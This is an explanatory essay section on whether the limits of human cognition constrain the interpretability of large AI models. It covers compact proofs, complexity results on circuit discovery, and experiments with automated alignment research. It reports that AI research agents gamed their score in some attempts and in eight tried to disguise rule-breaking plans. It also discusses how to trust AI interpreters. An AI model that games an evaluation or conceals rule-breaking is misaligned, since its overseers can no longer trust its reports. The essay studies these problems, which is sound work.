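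Writing out an explanation can reveal gaps in one's understanding, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends that scientists also state their predictions before they see the data and turn their theories into formal models, so that a mistaken theory can fail a test. The researchers who wrote descriptions of neurons did something similar when they scored each description on passages its author had not seen.

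This kind of overconfidence may do little harm while the outside source remains available. The review of physicians' expertise makes this point about doctors who will have the same reference works on the job. Engineers cannot count on having the tools they need during an outage, because the fault may also disable those tools.

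## Is human cognition what limits the interpretability of large models?

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument in AI Frontiers combines the claim that people can hold very little in mind at once with the claim that AI models may have no short explanation. Better tools could get around the first problem without helping with the second, so the two claims need separate tests.

### Does an explanation have to fit in one head?

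No explanation of a modern processor fits in a kilobyte. In Intel's prose specification for one component of the Core i7, the instructions alone filled two volumes, and the team that verified the component worked on one piece at a time. If an explanation had to fit in one person's short-term memory, nobody could explain a chip either. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that an explanation should "ideally" fit, so they were stating a preference more than a requirement.

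Working memory does limit how large each part of an explanation can be, because somebody has to be able to follow it. Halford's experiment suggests that a part with five unfamiliar variables that all interact is already too much. So the premise is false as a condition on explaining a whole system, but roughly right about the parts. This leaves open whether a large model can be divided into parts that small.

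### Would a short explanation let engineers shrink the model?

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny networks, built like language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by paying far more attention to larger numbers and copying the number they attend to most. Anyone who has read that one-sentence explanation could replace a network's roughly 8,300 weights with a one-line program.

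Hendrycks and Hiscott had this pattern in mind, and their inference seems sound for a complete explanation, because a paragraph that captured everything a leading model can do would itself be an implausibly small AI model.

Most questions about a model concern only part of its behavior. For example, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku internally identified Texas and then answered Austin. Knowing this doesn't help anyone build a smaller version of the model, because it explains only one prompt. So a single answer can have a short explanation even if nobody can shrink the model that produced it.

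The size of a working system is also weak evidence about the smallest system that could do the same job. Nearly every line of the original Riemann archive was in use, yet a version less than half a percent as long proves the same theorems. Likewise, learning a skill may require a much larger network than performing it does. But shrinking a whole model from terabytes to a kilobyte would be a far more extreme reduction, and nothing suggests that it is possible.

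### Do short explanations lose the rare cases?

This step matters most for safety, and good evidence supports it. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study in which researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that looking for explanations can lead people to overlook exceptions.

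Even the one-sentence account of the number-picking networks has exceptions. Copying works reliably only for numbers above about 6, so a network may go wrong when all four numbers are smaller than 7. This is the case for 2,401 of the 16.8 million possible lists, or about one in 7,000. Gross and colleagues could find this exception because there were only 64 numbers to inspect, and they needed just one more sentence to describe it.

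A short summary can be safe to use if somebody has recorded where it fails. Programmers do something similar when they write a test for an odd case and then forget about it. With a large language model, the exceptions are hard to find. Nobody can list all the prompts the model might receive, so even a person with unlimited memory would have to search for the exceptions.

### What if the model has no separate parts?

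Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models differ from chips and codebases, which engineers can understand piece by piece because people built them in pieces. They describe an AI model as a complex system, in which huge numbers of components influence one another through many weak connections. They compare it to a driver choosing between two similar parking spots. Sometimes the driver has a reason, such as shade from a tree, but often the choice comes from many small influences that the driver can't name.

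If a model produces an answer this way, the accurate explanation is a long list of small contributions, like the 12,111 genetic variants associated with height. Someone who could hold the whole list in mind could predict the answer but still could not single out one reason for it.

As evidence, Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. This shows that models have a lot of redundancy, which makes removal experiments hard to interpret. The parts could still have jobs of their own, because a machine with a spare pump also keeps running when one pump fails. Most neurons examined so far do seem to have their own jobs, though the model may use a great many neurons for each token.

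Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from higher-level patterns. In representation engineering, researchers look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using the method to make models more honest, harder to trick and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lends their approach some support, since subtracting one such pattern revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed.

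This approach gives a person much less to keep track of. But the objection about rare cases applies here too, because a pattern that accompanies honesty in most conversations may not accompany it in an unusual one. Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with meteorology also has a weakness. Forecasters can ignore individual molecules partly because gas molecules of the same kind behave alike, while each neuron in a network may have learned something different.

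### Questions that are hard for any reader

Some limits on interpretability come from computation rather than human memory. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied how much computation it takes to answer basic questions about a network's circuits. A typical question is whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most 20 neurons, meaning a set that produces the same output as the full network when everything else is switched off.

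A network with 1,000 neurons contains about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20, so nobody can try them all. A clever method might avoid most of that work, as a proof does for an adder. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no method can do so efficiently for every network, assuming that P ≠ NP, a conjecture most computer scientists believe. Their proof converts a different problem into a question about circuits:

1. Take a group of people, some of whom are friends, and ask whether *k* of them are all friends with one another. Computer scientists know this as the clique problem, and it is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for thousands of other problems that have resisted them for decades.
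2. Build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each friendship and two more. Five people with six friendships need 13 neurons.
3. Set the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons exactly when *k* people are all friends. For three people, that is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons.
4. A fast way to find small circuits would then be a fast way to solve the clique problem.

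The result applies to people, computers and any combination of the two. It also holds for networks that are easy to inspect, since the proof assumes that the investigator can see every weight and change anything.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended this to many other queries about multi-layer perceptrons, a basic kind of network that is also part of every large language model. In this table, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, and "hard" means no fast method exists if P ≠ NP.

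| Query | For one input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Can some small set of neurons produce the network's answer alone? | Hard | Harder still |
| Can removing some small set of neurons change the answer? | Hard | Hard |
| Does every sufficient circuit use at least one neuron from some small set? | Hard | Hard |
| Can the network lose any few neurons from a given group and still give the same answer? | Hard, but manageable if the group is small | Hard, but manageable if the group and the number of input neurons are small |
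| Which neurons respond to these inputs and not to those? | Fast | Unknown |
| Which circuit gives the same answer and contains at least one neuron it cannot lose? | Fast | Unknown |

Adolfi and colleagues proved that several kinds of approximate answer are also hard to find, so settling for a slightly larger circuit than necessary does not generally help. Keeping the network shallow does not generally help either.

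Someone who proposes a circuit for one input can check it by running the network once. Checking it for every input is harder, because they may have to search all the inputs for one where the circuit fails. Safety questions often require this second kind of check, since people want to know that a model will never help with an attack, whatever the prompt.

The last row of the table is a compromise in which a program removes neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then puts the last one back. The resulting circuit works and includes one neuron that is certainly needed, but may also contain hundreds that are not. Adolfi and colleagues think popular circuit-finding tools, which also remove one component at a time, are in effect solving this easier problem. That would explain why the tools' circuits are often larger than necessary and often fail on new inputs.

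All these results concern the worst case. The networks in the proof are built to encode puzzles, and a network trained on ordinary text may be much easier to analyse. Deciding whether two circuits always agree is also hard in general, yet chip engineers use equivalence checkers to do it for designs with billions of transistors. The checkers succeed because matching registers in the two designs let them split the job into smaller comparisons. Adolfi and colleagues note that many of the hard one-input queries can be given to the same kind of satisfiability solver that equivalence checkers use.

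Whether trained networks have any such helpful structure is an empirical question. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it, because existing tools give inconsistent results. But weak tools could also give inconsistent results on a network that is easy to interpret. Their theorems rule out a method guaranteed to work quickly on every network, but not one that usually works on the networks people build.

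There may also be several right answers, and a better memory wouldn't help researchers choose between them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that researchers can arrive at quite different circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis.

### Knowledge that has no summary

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives a different reason to doubt that trained networks have short explanations. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Each rule in a Go manual helps a little, but there is always much more to learn.

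They think most of what people and capable networks know is like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. By 2019 researchers had struggled to compress networks that recognise everyday objects below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not read the compressed versions either. At two bytes per parameter, a network of that size takes up 200 kilobytes for a single skill, which is 200 times the size of the paragraph that Hendrycks and Hiscott allow.

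This is a strong argument against a short description of a whole model, but a weaker one against understanding the model. No summary of an encyclopedia keeps all its facts, but a reader can still look up balloons. Length becomes a serious obstacle when the facts depend on one another, as in Go, where the value of one stone depends on many others.

Incompressibility is also a bigger problem for people than it would be for a reader with unlimited memory, who would not need a summary. Lillicrap and Kording say that future AI systems might understand networks that humans never can.

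In the meantime, they recommend studying how networks learn. The code that defines and trains an image-recognition network can be under 100 lines, and students understand it. Such knowledge is very useful for building the next network but less useful for judging a finished one, since Gross and colleagues note that networks trained in similar ways can perform equally well with quite different weights. Someone who knows how a network was trained still has to examine it to find out whether it has learned a dangerous behavior.

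### Turning explanations into proofs

AI systems already do much of the work of examining a model's parts and describing what they do. Researchers can test these descriptions, but only on particular cases. A proof assistant's kernel can reject any invalid step because the rules and the statement are exact, but a description like "This neuron responds to places in Colorado" is not exact enough for a kernel to check.

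Gross and colleagues tried to close this gap for their number-picking networks. They wrote a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a network's weights, and proved that the network's true accuracy is never lower. The simplest such program tries every possible list. A good explanation of the network should allow a much shorter calculation, because it shows which cases the program can skip or treat together.

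They tried 102 strategies on all 151 networks. These are four of them, with average results:

| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it tries all 16.8 million lists | about 140 trillion | 99.92%, the true figure |
| The network's division into three pathways | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also what each pathway does | about 2 million | 70.2% |
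| The same, but without allowing for quantities that hardly vary | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last two take about the same work, but the one that makes better use of what the researchers knew guarantees twice as much. Researchers can therefore grade explanations by whether they allow a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee or both, rather than by how convincing they sound.

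The guarantees weaken because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation is slightly off at every layer, and each layer could enlarge the error by 10%. After 20 layers, the error could be nearly seven times as large. In practice many errors may cancel, but this can't be used in the proof unless somebody shows why they cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

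They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why small errors don't build up. An AI interpreter would then have the same difficulty as a person. One possible solution, which they suggest for future work, is to settle for estimates of typical behavior instead of worst-case guarantees.

Later researchers have applied the idea to other small problems. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that compute the combined effect of two successive rearrangements of several objects. Its explanation gave shorter proofs and better accuracy guarantees than earlier ones, and for a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) covers networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Earlier researchers had found the method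 these networks use but left one layer unexplained, and this paper explains that layer with a formal proof.

Nobody has come close to doing this for a large language model. The number-picking networks have a single layer and a task that anyone can state exactly. A guarantee of 95% accuracy also does not identify which lists are in the other 5%, so it would not resolve concerns about rare cases.

### AI researchers with a score to improve

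People may not always need an explanation to fix a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception, inventing facts and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the results. A separate program scored every retrained model on several tests and disqualified those that had lost general ability.

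For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's score on another test that the agents were never told about. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to write down an idea. These people proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human ideas closed 20%.

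The contest was uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, the agents made real progress. They needed a score to do this, but they did not first have to explain how the model produced the behaviour.

Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating to raise the score in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. The same AI model powered the agents and confirmed the cheating, so it may have failed to recognize some cases, and the true number may be higher.

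Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research without a clear score, and that agents have no target to work towards when a kind of misbehaviour is too new or rare to have a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why such research is risky to hand over to agents. When people cannot easily check a result, their approval is not evidence that it is right. Agents could then repeat the same kind of mistake without anyone noticing, and developers might release a dangerous model as a result.

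Another study from August, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested AI judgement on a task with no objective score. It asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Ten researchers had rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher saw a clear difference. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with that researcher 60% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Other researchers would have agreed about 77% of the time, by the study's estimate.

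Some of the models' errors were basic. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to.

The human judgments used as the standard are not very reliable either. Baig and colleagues found that, before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and in 17% of the disagreements one of them had misread the proposal. A small benchmark based on ten people's opinions cannot establish who is right about a proposal, but it does show that, in August, AI models could not reliably stand in for experienced researchers on this kind of decision.

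### What still passes through people

People still choose most of the questions. Chip engineers could have searched for leaks like Spectre years earlier, but hardly anyone had asked whether work that a processor starts and then discards could reveal a secret. AI agents can help choose some of the questions. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, but people had decided which ten kinds of misbehaviour to study and how to measure them.

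They also have to state what counts as safe. Chen and colleagues defined deception as a model under pressure saying something it knows to be false. A model that misleads people by leaving out an important fact could do well on tests based on that definition. An AI system could suggest a broader one, but only people can say whether it covers what they care about. Human memory is a constraint because somebody has to read and understand the definition. An account of how an AI model should behave in every situation would be much longer and less exact than a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which takes a few lines.

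AI systems can sometimes find new concepts before people do. Claude found the decisive idea in the Riemann proof. Jonas and Kording could not explain a processor without looking for adders, and large language models may contain mechanisms that nobody has a word for yet. If an AI interpreter discovers one, people will still have to learn the concept before they can use it in their own questions, and Tao expects this kind of learning to be much slower than the discovery.

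Finally, people have to decide which interpreters to trust. If one AI model reports that another is safe, a third can check the report, but then people need a reason to trust the third. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof used programs that different people had written separately. It is harder to get independent checks from AI models, which may have learned from much of the same text and make the same mistakes. Developers could also hide a known fault in a model and see whether the interpreter finds it, though an interpreter that finds planted faults might still miss one that arose in training.
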